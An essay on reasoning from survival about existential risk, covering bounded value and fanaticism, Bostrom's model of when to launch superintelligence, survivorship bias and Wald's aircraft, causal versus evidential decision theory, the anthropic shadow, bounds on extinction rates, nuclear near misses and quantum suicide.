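Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One of his objections is that people who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt. They may even have to refuse a gamble until they learn about those events, despite knowing that they would prefer it whatever they learned. This conflicts with the reasoning of Savage's businessman, who buys the property because he would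 buy it whoever won the election.

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value. If survival can never be worth more than a trillion lives, a step that leads to a million deaths is justified only if it raises our chance of survival by at least one in a million. MacAskill and Assadi think a limit has some intuitive appeal. They describe a peaceful, free and happy world and say they wouldn't give it up for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

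But they also find serious problems with a limit. The value of an extra good life would depend on how much good already exists elsewhere, so Wilkinson's point about Egypt applies. It is also hard to believe that the badness of suffering has a limit, because a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If good is limited and bad isn't, a tiny chance of a vast hell can outweigh everything we hope for, which can make extinction look attractive and lets the mugger use threats instead of promises.

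Another way is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than one in ten thousand, roughly a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day, which such men don't usually worry about. But small risks add up. The chance of dying on any one car journey is far below Buffon's limit, so a driver who ignored that chance would never wear a seat belt, though the risk over a lifetime of driving is well above the limit. We could apply the limit to the lifetime of driving instead, but then we have to decide which risks to group together. A hundred laboratories might each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a deadly virus, though together they run a risk of one in ten thousand.

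Wilkinson is right that all of these escapes have drawbacks. Still, accepting some of those drawbacks seems more reasonable than handing over the wallet, particularly when nobody can estimate the tiny probability. A survival argument that works even if *V* covers only the eight billion people alive today avoids most of this dispute.

### Counting only people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) has since done a calculation of that kind, and it points towards taking a very large risk. He asks when we should launch superintelligence if we care only about people who already exist. Because about 170,000 of them die every day, he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

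In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

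That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then supposes that safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, while people go on dying as they wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Rearranging his formula for the best delay shows that we should launch once the risk is down to

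(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk starts at 50%, this gives:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long delays make sense only when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a short delay is enough if it is very fast.

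In later versions of the model, delays usually get longer if people care less about distant years or value a tenth century of life less than a first. Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

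The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The figure also comes from an average, which ignores how the years are distributed among people. Killing 97% of humanity for certain and giving the other 3% 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom himself notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

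The larger objection is that the model leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a tiny reduction in risk could justify millions of years of delay, but in this model a 19% chance of extinction can be low enough to go ahead. The two results are consistent because he has changed whose lives count. He originally planned to cover future generations too, but the online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says he set this aside for later work, which "might never get done".

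A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would use the paper to justify speed, quoting its surgery comparison and forgetting its assumptions. The critic added that ordinary people want things the model doesn't count, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral standpoint all things considered, but that it might be one part of a better view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent.

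Even someone who counts future generations might accept some risk, because waiting leaves humanity exposed to other dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs those dangers against the danger of launching AGI and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Developers who care mainly about their own survival should accept more risk. Better safety techniques may lower the risk enough for such developers to launch a system they would otherwise have held back, so spreading those techniques could sometimes make a catastrophe more likely.

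## What surviving worlds show about causes

We also need to know how much X changes our chance of survival, however much survival is worth. People who make survival arguments usually try to learn this from the surviving worlds. They conclude that X helps if all or most survivors did X.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 worlds in danger, 900 do X and 100 don't. If 2% of the worlds that do X survive and 10% of the others do, there are 28 survivors, 18 of which did X. That is 64% of survivors, but only because 90% of all the worlds did X, and the worlds that didn't were five times as likely to survive.

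A better test is to compare the survivors with all worlds. Ninety per cent of all worlds did X but only 64% of survivors did, so worlds that did X were less likely to survive than worlds that didn't. If 99% of survivors had done X, worlds that did X would have been more likely to survive.

### Wald's aircraft

The mathematician Abraham Wald made this kind of comparison during the Second World War. In the popular story, American bombers came home with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage, and the military wanted to armour it. Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there hadn't come home. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and don't recommend putting armour anywhere. But W. Allen Wallis, a member of the same wartime research group, later recalled that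 the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised ways to estimate which parts were really vulnerable.

Wald's memoranda explain why returning planes alone can't show which hits bring planes down. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in one of them. The enemy may never hit the other area, or planes hit there may never get home. To tell which, Wald needed to know where hits land on all planes, including the lost ones. He suggested working this out from how the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or by shooting dummy bullets at a plane and recording where they strike.

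In an invented example, Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, sends out 400 planes and gets 359 back, with 202 hits between them. From the number that return with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, he works out that a plane survives a single hit 85% of the time. He assumes that each part receives hits in proportion to its area, and that earlier hits don't make a plane easier to bring down. Then:

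chance of surviving a hit on a part = (its share of hits on returning planes ÷ its share of all hits) × 85%

| Part | Share of all hits | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 95% |

The returning planes have twice as many holes in the fuselage as in the engines, but a hit on an engine is about eight times as likely to bring a plane down.

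The same formula works for the thousand worlds. Dividing the 64% of survivors that did X by the 90% of all worlds that did, then multiplying by the 2.8% of worlds that survive, gives 2%, the survival rate with X. But worlds have no equivalent of the dummy bullet. Someone who imagines several surviving worlds and notices that they all have a safety plan still has to estimate how many lost worlds had one too.

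### Finding X and making X happen

Wald could treat the hits as the cause of the losses because gunners don't choose where to hit a plane based on how sturdy it is. But a world's inhabitants do X for reasons, and those reasons may themselves affect whether the world survives.

Suppose 100 of our 1,000 worlds are competent. All 100 do X, and 30 survive. The other 900 are incompetent, and none of them does X or survives. Every survivor did X, while only 10% of all worlds did, so X now passes the test it failed before. But an incompetent world that copies X may still gain nothing, because copying one habit of competent worlds doesn't make it competent.

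The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes finding X from making X happen. Conditioning gives P(survival | X), the probability of survival in worlds where we find X. Intervening, as Pearl calls it, gives P(survival | do(X)), the probability of survival if we make X happen. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) points out that people choosing a policy usually want the second. To calculate it, we remove the links between X and its normal causes and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In our example, competence would no longer determine which worlds do X. All 1,000 would do it, and 900 would still be incompetent.

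What happens next depends on why the 30 worlds survived:

| What produces survival | P(survival given X) | P(survival given do(X)) | P(survival given do(no X)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence alone | 30% | 3% | 3% |
| X alone | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Both together | 30% | 3% | 0% |

The incompetent worlds gain from copying the competent ones only if X works without competence. If X needs competence, the competent worlds should still keep doing it.

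All three explanations fit the thousand worlds equally well, because no competent world went without X and no incompetent one tried it. To tell them apart, we would need a few exceptions to study or a good account of how X works. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that predicting the effect of an intervention takes more information than the observed probabilities contain. For the case where competence alone produces the outcome, *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that forcing X leaves the outcome's probabilities unchanged, though observing X can change them. A machine planner that learns by copying successful runs can make the same mistake as the incompetent worlds.

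A hidden cause can also make a useful step look harmful. In the first example, the 900 worlds that did X may have done it because they were in much greater danger than the other 100. If all 900 would have been lost without X, then X saved the 18 that survived, despite the low survival rate.

### False connections among survivors

Comparing equally competent worlds would help show what X does in the second example. But comparing only worlds that survived can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated things that both affect survival. Epidemiologists call a common effect of two things a collider, and *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* contrasts it with a confounder. Researchers can go wrong by failing to account for a confounder, such as competence, or by selecting cases based on a collider.

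Suppose that half of 1,000 worlds face an easy technical problem and half face a hard one, and that half of each group have careful governments. A world survives if its problem is easy or its government is careful, so only the 250 worlds with hard problems and careless governments are lost. Among the survivors, half of the worlds with easy problems have careful governments, while all of those with hard problems do. Someone who saw only the survivors might conclude that a hard problem makes a government careful, even though careful governments were equally common in both groups before any worlds were lost.

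Researchers can make the same mistake when they study stroke patients. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* gives an example in which a biological marker and extra physiotherapy are each associated with better recovery but are unrelated to each other. If researchers look only at patients who recovered well, those without the marker are more likely to have had extra therapy, so the marker and the therapy seem linked.

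Looking only at survivors can make a harmful treatment seem better than it is. *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research* models stroke experiments in which the treatment and the initial injury size both affect the animals' welfare, and the sickest die or have to be put down. At the start, the treatment is unrelated to injury size. But if the treatment harms the animals, those that also had large injuries are especially likely to die. The treated survivors may then be mostly animals with small injuries, which would have done fairly well anyway. A drastic policy could look good among surviving worlds for the same reason, if only the most robust worlds survive it.

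Random assignment doesn't prevent this if some subjects die before anyone measures them. *Reducing bias in experimental ecology through directed acyclic graphs* describes an experiment that grew seedlings of twelve Chilean rainforest trees in bright and dim light. More seedlings died in dim light, and slow-growing plants are generally more likely to die. The surviving dim-light seedlings were therefore probably faster growers than average, so the experiment may have understated how much shade slowed growth. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that using a selected sample can substantially distort estimates both of how common something is and of how one thing is related to another. Researchers often accept the first problem but assume that the second is minor.

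### Acting for the sake of good news

So far we have assumed that a step is worth taking only if it causes survival, but some philosophers disagree. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good the news would be if you learned you had done it, while causal decision theory rates it by what it causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls acts that do well by the first standard auspicious and acts that do well by the second efficacious.

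The standard example is Newcomb's problem. You can take a closed box, or take both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) gives her a 90% chance of being right, so taking one box has an evidential value of $900,000 and taking both has an evidential value of $101,000. A causal decision theorist replies that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way.

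If a "state" is something your act can't change, such as what is in the box, the two theories use these formulas:

evidential value of an act = sum of P(state | act) × value of the act in that state

causal value of an act = sum of P(state) × value of the act in that state

Suppose that competence alone produces survival in the competent and incompetent worlds. Survival is worth 100 units, and X does 1 unit of harm. You don't know which kind of world you live in, but 10% of worlds are competent.

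| | Evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|
| Do X | 30% × 100 − 1 = 29 | 3% × 100 − 1 = 2 |
| Don't do X | 0 | 3% × 100 = 3 |

Evidential decision theorists say you should do X even though it has no effect on survival, because doing it would be excellent evidence that your world is competent. They can add that worlds that do X fare better than worlds that don't, just as people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the competent worlds would have fared slightly better if they had skipped X.

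But the evidential view can make the argument work only while you are unsure whether your world is competent. If you already know that it isn't, doing X can't be evidence that it is. To justify X, you would have to think that X does some good by itself.

Knowing your own motives can have much the same effect. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a common cause can influence a rational person's actions only through their beliefs and desires, so once they know these, the act gives them no further evidence about the cause. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, illustrates this with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. Someone who notices that they like cigarettes already has evidence that they carry the gene. Smoking gives them no more, so even an evidential decision theorist can smoke.

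Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because noticing a desire is like feeling a tickle that reveals the hidden cause. It applies quite well to survival arguments. Governments in competent worlds presumably do X because they understand the danger. A government that does X because it has heard that survivors do X has a different motive. If it knows this, it has little reason to take its choice as a sign of competence.

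The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to this defence. David Lewis objected that some people don't know their own beliefs and desires, and Paul Horwich that someone might know them without knowing how they lead to a choice. Huttegger models deliberation as a gradual process and finds that the two theories agree more often than philosophers had thought. In his model, they conflict only when a person expects not to be fully effective in carrying out decisions. Khan extends the model to a problem in which Death predicts whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and goes to the predicted city to meet you. As soon as you lean towards one city, the other looks safer. Under one plausible version of the model, deliberation doesn't always lead to the same answer.

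Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that the evidential view is wrong even in cases without an uncanny predictor. In their example, captors have tossed a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which has a 90% chance of being red if he will be tortured and a 10% chance if he will be freed. When the light is red, he can pay a dollar to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

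If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the light he sees may be one he rigged, so it is weaker evidence and his estimate drops. Under evidential decision theory, he should pay, even though the coin has already landed. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that this depends on disputed assumptions about what people should believe after losing their memory. Still, doing a harmful X only because it would be a good sign looks a lot like paying to rig the light.

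### When survival is unlikely

If we probably won't survive, the worlds where we do may be very unlike the one we expect. A post on the forum LessWrong uses this to argue that people shouldn't focus on flourishing, in MacAskill's sense, when survival is improbable. Its author accepts that the arithmetic could still favour flourishing, because even with a 99% chance of extinction, some work might make the surviving futures more than a hundred times better. But it is hard to know what that work would be.

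Most surviving worlds are fairly ordinary continuations of the present if survival is likely. But if survival is unlikely, something strange has probably happened in the worlds that survive, such as a coup carried out with AI or a collapse that destroyed most human knowledge, and familiar trends are then a poor guide to what would help.

Supposing that we survive can even change our moral beliefs. In the post's example, someone is unsure whether animals matter as much as humans and whether anyone can build machines as smart as humans. Both questions depend partly on whether humans are special. If they are, such machines are more likely to be impossible, and animals probably matter less. Survival is much more likely if the machines are impossible, so supposing that we survive lowers this person's confidence that animals matter as much as humans from 59% to 34%.

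That change follows from a simple set of assumptions. Let the chance that animals matter equally be 10% if humans are special and 80% if they aren't. With a 30% chance that humans are special, the overall chance that animals matter equally is 59%. If supposing that we survive raises that 30% to about 66%, the overall chance falls to 34%.

This inference is sound for surviving worlds in general, but it may not hold for the worlds that X saves. If X is a way to survive building very smart machines, it saves worlds where such machines are possible, and humans are less likely to be special in those worlds. Causing survival also doesn't change how much animals matter.

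Worlds that survive against the odds may also have little in common. Suppose we would go extinct if governments showed ordinary good sense. We might survive because they were unusually wise and acted on early warnings, or because they were unusually foolish and started a nuclear war that stopped AI development. Giving governments more power over AI companies might improve the future in the first case and make it worse in the second.

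The post's author admits that this is partly an intuition, and it won't always be right. If there were only one narrow way to survive, the survivors would all have used it. But each additional strange way to survive makes it harder to show that every surviving world contains X.

An upheaval that saves a world may also undo earlier work. If today's policies would probably lead to extinction, then in many surviving worlds an upheaval will have ended those policies, along with any careful improvements people had made to them.

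The post makes an exception for cases where survival depends on one local stroke of luck. Suppose it depends entirely on the random numbers that engineers use to start training one AI model, with a 1% chance of a good set. The surviving worlds would then be rare but otherwise ordinary, and the author's three worries would mostly disappear. But these survivors did the same things as the worlds that were lost, so copying them would not improve anyone's chances. The author also expects stranger worlds to make up most of the survivors on most views.

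## What a record of survival shows about risk

People also use survival to judge past risks. Nuclear-armed countries have confronted each other for more than seventy years without a nuclear war, and some people conclude that the danger must be small or that deterrence must have worked. Others answer that we might not be here to discuss such a war if it had happened, so our survival isn't evidence either way. Survival is usually some evidence of low danger or successful deterrence, but weaker evidence than the first group assumes.

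### The anthropic shadow

Anthropic reasoning takes into account that people can gather evidence only where people exist. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) applied this reasoning to natural catastrophes and argued that Earth's history makes the worst ones look rarer than they are. If they are right, this is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because we can observe only some of the cases, as Wald's colleagues could inspect only the planes that returned.

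Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano, in some period of the past. *P* is the probability that it happened, before we take our own existence into account. *Q* is the probability that humanity survives if it happens. We could then exist after a quiet period, which has probability 1 − *P*, or after an eruption that spared us, which has probability *PQ*. So:

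probability of a past catastrophe, given that we exist = *PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 0.5 and *Q* is 0.1, this comes to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. Out of a thousand planets like ours, 500 have the eruption, and everybody dies on 450 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, only 50 of which had an eruption. If the inhabitants take 9% as the risk of an eruption, their estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5.

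The factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. If eruptions always kill everyone, every inhabited planet has a record free of eruptions, however common they are. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that history should give us no confidence in our estimates for such events.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use the term "anthropic shadow" for the catastrophes that we could not find in our own past. We could never discover, for instance, that an asteroid 100 kilometres wide had hit Earth within the last million years, because we would not exist if it had. They expect the problem to affect estimates that rest mainly on Earth's own records, including those for supereruptions and large impacts. Estimates for exploding stars are less affected, because astronomers can count explosions in other galaxies, which would not have killed us.

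### Counting survival as evidence

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the formula but denies that it means our estimates are too low. The formula predicts what survivors will find in their records when the risk is known, whereas we have the record and want to know the risk.

Suppose that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving any given eruption, and that our planet has been through eleven periods with one eruption, which we survived. The observed rate is 1 in 11 per period. The true risk might also be 1 in 11, or it might be 1 in 2, because people can only look back on a record of eruptions that humanity survived.

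| | Risk of 1 in 2 | Risk of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, if we survive | 39% | 10% |
| Chance of surviving with exactly one eruption | 0.05% | 3.9% |

The middle row shows the shadow. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is 1 in 2 as it is if the risk is 1 in 11. But surviving that long is about 280 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 11. Together, these make what we have observed about 72 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 11.

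We would get the same 72 if we had tossed a coin eleven times, seen one head, and compared a 1 in 2 chance of heads with a 1 in 11 chance. The deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect this figure, because we have a 10% chance of surviving one eruption however likely eruptions are. Thomas compares the mistake to neglecting a base rate, as when a doctor reads a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

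Thomas responds to the objection that we can't count our survival as evidence because we had to find ourselves alive. In Thomas's example, a man studies ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but that is no evidence about the diet's effects, because he chose people who had already reached 100. If he had picked ten people when they were young and they had all reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. *How to Select Observers* (2020) makes a related distinction between somebody else picking a person from a group and the person simply being in it, and finds that selection effects tend to arise only in the first case.

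To decide which case is more like ours, Thomas imagines a Martian called Jill, whose planet is perfectly safe. She studies Earth's history and finds a long period without a fatal eruption. She would have existed even if everyone on Earth had died, so she can treat the record like any other data and conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same record. The only relevant thing he knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack, and it is hard to see how that could be evidence about volcanoes.

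Toby Crisford had made much the same case in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for a second round. But players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for players who switch. A commenter who had defended ignoring survival came to think that position was incoherent, though he was still uncomfortable "pretending we could have observed non-existence".

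### Two ways to count observers

Thomas assumes that if we know the chance of an eruption, our confidence that one will happen should match it, even though eruptions affect how many people ever live. He expects some philosophers to dispute this. Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the number of observers is uncertain, and two rules for doing so are well known.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers in your world. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence that there are many observers, so you first weight each possible world by its number of observers.

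The rules can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose that the total number of humans who ever live is equally likely to be a billion or a trillion, and you learn that you are number 45,639,104. Self-sampling then makes the smaller total a thousand times as likely as the larger, because you are a thousand times as likely to draw any particular early place from a billion people as from a trillion. Philosophers call this reasoning the doomsday argument. Self-indication starts by making the larger total a thousand times as likely as the smaller, and learning your number cancels that advantage, so the odds are even.

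In *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023), Jessica Taylor applies both rules to the Cold War. In her example, half of all worlds are dangerous. A cold war would have a 99% chance of causing extinction in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in any other. Half the worlds of each kind have a cold war. Each world has a billion people before the time of the cold war and another billion after it, unless humanity has died out.

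Before you know when you live, self-sampling gives a 50% chance that your world is dangerous. Self-indication gives 44%, because dangerous worlds have fewer people on average. Then you learn that you live after a cold war. Of the worlds that had one, only 1% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safer ones are still inhabited, and all the inhabited worlds have the same population. Both rules now give odds of 90 to 1 that your world is safer.

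The rules still give different estimates of how much longer humanity will last, because possible futures differ in population. But that is the doomsday argument, which would apply even to people with no catastrophes to worry about in their past.

Crisford found only one defence of the anthropic shadow that he thought might work. It assumes that there are a great many inhabited planets, and that you should think of yourself as a random pick from only those observers at the same stage of their planet's history as you. It isn't clear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens. Bostrom, one of the idea's originators, has argued that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they don't depend much on which observers we count.

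The anthropic shadow still has defenders. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, points out that self-indication can favour safer planets only if safer planets are possible. If every Earth-like planet faces frequent sterilising catastrophes, we have been lucky. That is correct, but we would need to learn from physics or geology that every such planet is dangerous, because our own quiet history is no evidence for it.

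Turchin mainly worries that a catastrophe may be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off. He suggests runaway global warming as an example and wants researchers to prepare ways of cooling the planet in an emergency. His worry applies only if the conditions for a catastrophe have been building up, which doesn't happen with a purely random hazard. If people are changing the atmosphere faster than it has ever changed before, Earth's past stability is also a weak guide to its future, which is a reason for caution even without the anthropic shadow.

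### Bounds on the risk of extinction

Some researchers have tried to set an upper bound on natural risk without being misled by their own survival. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that would destroy whole regions of space. The hardest to rule out is vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see that it had happened somewhere else.

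Tegmark and Bostrom solved this problem by looking at when Earth formed. If such events were common, few regions would last long, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed early. But Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They took an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time *t* and multiplied it by *e*^(−*t*/τ), the chance that a region lasts until then if the average time to destruction is τ. This gave them the range of formation dates observers should expect to find.

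If τ were less than 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as Earth. If it were less than 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the risk at no more than about one in a billion per year. Collisions in particle accelerators had raised fears of a similar disaster. Nature produces such collisions at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, so the risk from accelerators is at most about one in a trillion per year.

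Thomas thinks this method discards evidence because it treats the existence of observers as given. If we also count our region's 13.7 billion years of survival as evidence, the 95% bound on τ rises from 2.5 billion to 4.5 billion years, which makes the risk look even smaller.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to bound the yearly extinction rate, μ. At that rate, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*^(−μ*t*). They asked how high μ would have to be for our chance of surviving this long to be one in ten, or one in a million.

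| Record of survival | Annual risk that makes it 10 times less likely | Annual risk that makes it a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

They then tested whether a selection effect could bias these results. Humans may have needed a long time to develop language and science, in which case anyone able to date fossils would necessarily find a long human history. In the first of their four models, humans have a constant chance each year of becoming able to date fossils. Even if that chance is tiny, the 1 in 87,000 bound rises by less than a factor of two, and the 1 in 14,000 bound rises by about a fifth.

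Our long history is evidence against a high extinction rate, because a high rate would leave only the species that developed science very quickly. If humans would normally take a million years to develop science but went extinct after a thousand years on average, the few who developed it in time would typically have taken only about a thousand years. Their history would be much shorter than ours.

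The bounds fail if science almost never develops in much less than 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find this implausible, since art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. Thomas argues that no correction is necessary even if science does take that long, because lasting 200,000 years is itself evidence of a low extinction rate.

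Other species provide a rough check. Fossils suggest that hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) typically lasted about 620,000 years per species, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the record. These lifespans are comfortably within the bounds from *Homo sapiens* and close to the tightest one. But all of these bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined, so they don't cover new ones such as nuclear weapons.

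### Nuclear war and near misses

Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (2025), argues that 62 uneventful years should modestly lower our estimate of the annual risk of nuclear war. A simple calculation shows why the change should be modest:

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 62 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The record is strong evidence against a 10% annual risk of nuclear war, but it hardly helps us choose between 0.1% and 1%. At 1% a year, a nuclear war within the next century is more likely than not. Dynomight gives the example of someone who has juggled chainsaws every weekend for a few months and calls it safe. We already had good reasons to think juggling chainsaws was dangerous, and a few months without an accident isn't enough to outweigh them.

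A selection effect would barely change these figures, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Suppose a war had a 50% chance of happening and humanity had a 90% chance of surviving it. By Ćirković's formula, 47% of inhabited worlds would then have a nuclear war in their past, very close to the true risk of 50%. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the argument to disasters that leave far fewer people alive. Even if every war halved the later population, a third of the people living afterwards would have a war in their past. So if wars were likely, it would still be rather surprising to find none.

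We can learn even less from the record about deterrence. Suppose that the annual risk has been 0.5%. Deterrence may have cut it from 5%, raised it from 0.1%, or made no difference because leaders didn't want a war anyway. The chance of 62 quiet years is 73% in all three cases. To tell them apart, we would need to know what would have happened without deterrence.

Near misses provide information that the absence of war can't. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, Kennedy's odds would make the risk of extinction that year more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes. The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence against his estimate, because that estimate gave peace at least an even chance.

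A long run of such crises would be different. If there had been ten, each with a one in three chance of war, we would have had less than a 2% chance of getting through them all. With a 5% chance of war each time, we would have had a 60% chance. So a long list of near misses shows that dangerous situations are common, but also suggests that each was less likely to end in war than it seemed at the time. A commenter on *Nuclear war anthropics* recommends looking for reasons the risk was lower, such as safeguards we didn't know about, before deciding that a miracle saved us.

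Knowing what went wrong in each near miss also helps you estimate the risk. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropically blind*, a commenter describes a game in which you die only if several coins all come up 1 in the same round. Each coin either always comes up 0 or is fair, and you don't know which. Suppose you have survived many rounds with two coins and have seen each come up 1, in different rounds. You now know that both coins are fair, so your chance of dying in the next round is one in four.

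The coins could stand for a warning system that raises a false alarm and an officer who believes it. If each has failed before, it is not very reassuring that they haven't yet failed together, especially since a crisis could make both failures more likely. Another participant pointed out that this has nothing to do with anthropic reasoning. If two 1s meant that you found a diamond, you would estimate your chance of finding it in the same way.

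### What the shadow changes for policy

If the anthropic shadow is real, governments shouldn't take comfort from Earth's long survival when they assess events that would kill everyone. They should rely on evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived, such as surveys of asteroids, observations of distant stars and the physics of particle collisions. They would also have more reason to be careful with experiments that have no natural precedent. But anyone who proposed a drastic action would still have to show how much it would reduce the danger.

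If Thomas is right, the long record of survival counts fully as evidence, and it weakens survival arguments about natural catastrophes. At an annual risk of 1 in 870,000, the chance of natural extinction over a century is about 0.01%. A step that removed all of that risk would be justified only if survival were worth nearly nine thousand times the harm the step caused.

The dispute matters much less for nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and advanced AI. Our records of surviving these dangers cover decades at most. Even if we count every year without a catastrophe as evidence of safety, the records are compatible with risks high enough to justify expensive precautions and with risks many times lower. Estimates have to come mostly from near misses and from studying how a catastrophe would happen.

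## Whether outcomes nobody lives to see can be ignored

Some people reason that, when deciding whether to take a gamble, we can ignore any outcome that nobody would survive to experience. They consider only how things will go for the survivors and leave out the lost worlds, even if our own gamble is what ruined them. This makes almost any gamble look safe. The boldest form of this reasoning, which comes from discussions of quantum physics, implies that a player has nothing to fear from Russian roulette.

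### Quantum suicide

Quantum mechanics usually gives only probabilities, such as a 50% chance that an atom will decay within the hour. On the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, both results happen. The world divides into branches, one where the atom decays and one where it doesn't, with a copy of you in each. Every branch has a weight that matches the ordinary probability, so a 1% result happens in branches with 1% of the weight. Physicists disagree about whether this interpretation is right.

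The roboticist Hans Moravec described a deadly version of such an experiment in the 1980s, and the physicist Max Tegmark made it famous in 1997. Each time you pull the trigger of a gun, it measures a particle. Half the time it fires and kills you, and half the time it only clicks. If many worlds is true, there is always a branch where you are alive to hear the click. You hear nothing in the other branch, so Tegmark concluded that you should be certain of hearing a click, though a bystander should expect to see you die half the time.

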